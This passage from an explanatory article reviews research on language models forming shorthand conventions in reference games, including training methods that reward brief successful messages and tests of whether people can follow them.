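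The basket game also suggests that any difference in how people and models see things depends on the pictures. People followed GPT-5.2's first descriptions of real baskets without unusual difficulty. At the start, pairs did worse when the person gave the descriptions, which were much shorter than GPT-5.2's own. Reporting the tangram results separately for human and model describers would show whether GPT-5 had the same trouble.

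### Teaching a model to shorten its messages

Prompts that demand one or two words are specific to these games, so some researchers have trained models to form conventions without being asked. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took their examples from 2,000 television scripts, using a program to find places where a character mentioned something again in fewer words. They then trained the model to be more likely to use the short phrase on a later mention and less likely on the first, when a listener would not yet know what it meant. The model also learned to produce a special marker before a repeated mention.

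They tested the result in a text-only game. The sender had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and each object was the target six times. Google's Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama 3.1 by 14%, from 48 to 42. Neither had seen this game during training. Human senders reached 17 characters, but this excludes the 35.5% of people who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some had misunderstood the instructions. The receiver was another language model, so the test did not measure whether people could follow the shorter messages.

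Vaduguru and colleagues did test people, using a model trained on simulated games instead of scripts. One cycle of their method works as follows.

1. The sender, based on Google's Gemma 3, writes four possible messages for the target.
2. A receiver model, which has the record of earlier rounds, guesses the target from each message.
3. The program finds the shortest message that led to a correct guess. It marks this message as better than every message that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
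4. The program adds one of the four attempts to the record at random, and the game continues with the next target.

After 400 to 500 such games, training makes the sender more likely to write the preferred messages. If "man in a red jacket with a kite", "man in a red jacket" and "red jacket" all succeed but "man" fails, "red jacket" is preferred to the other three. The program compares only messages written for the same round, and never rewards the sender for being briefer than it was before. Messages can still get shorter over a game, because a receiver that has seen the earlier rounds can understand less explicit ones.

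The receiver's weights stayed fixed while the sender learned, which removes one common source of language drift. When people acted as receivers and chose among four candidates, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game and success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this sender than to one trained for success alone.

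Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. The sender trained for success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the photograph games. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, a GPT-5-mini receiver did little better than chance. Penalising length therefore saves people time but makes them somewhat less accurate.

The tangram version needed an extra step because Gemma at first could not give different figures distinct descriptions. This difficulty fits the suspicion that GPT-5 also processes images poorly. Vaduguru and colleagues used descriptions written by people to retrain the part of Gemma that processes images. Their claim to need no additional human data applies to the simulated games, not to this retraining.

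The results show that people can follow conventions a model has introduced, at least with four pictures and a model that always sends. Not all the human senders in the same study were better than the model at establishing conventions. Nine of the 30 who described photographs and six of the 12 who described tangrams kept changing their wording late in the game, and people took longer to respond to them. The trained model never had to understand a name that a person had invented or use it in its own next message, and mixed pairs have to do both when the partners take turns.
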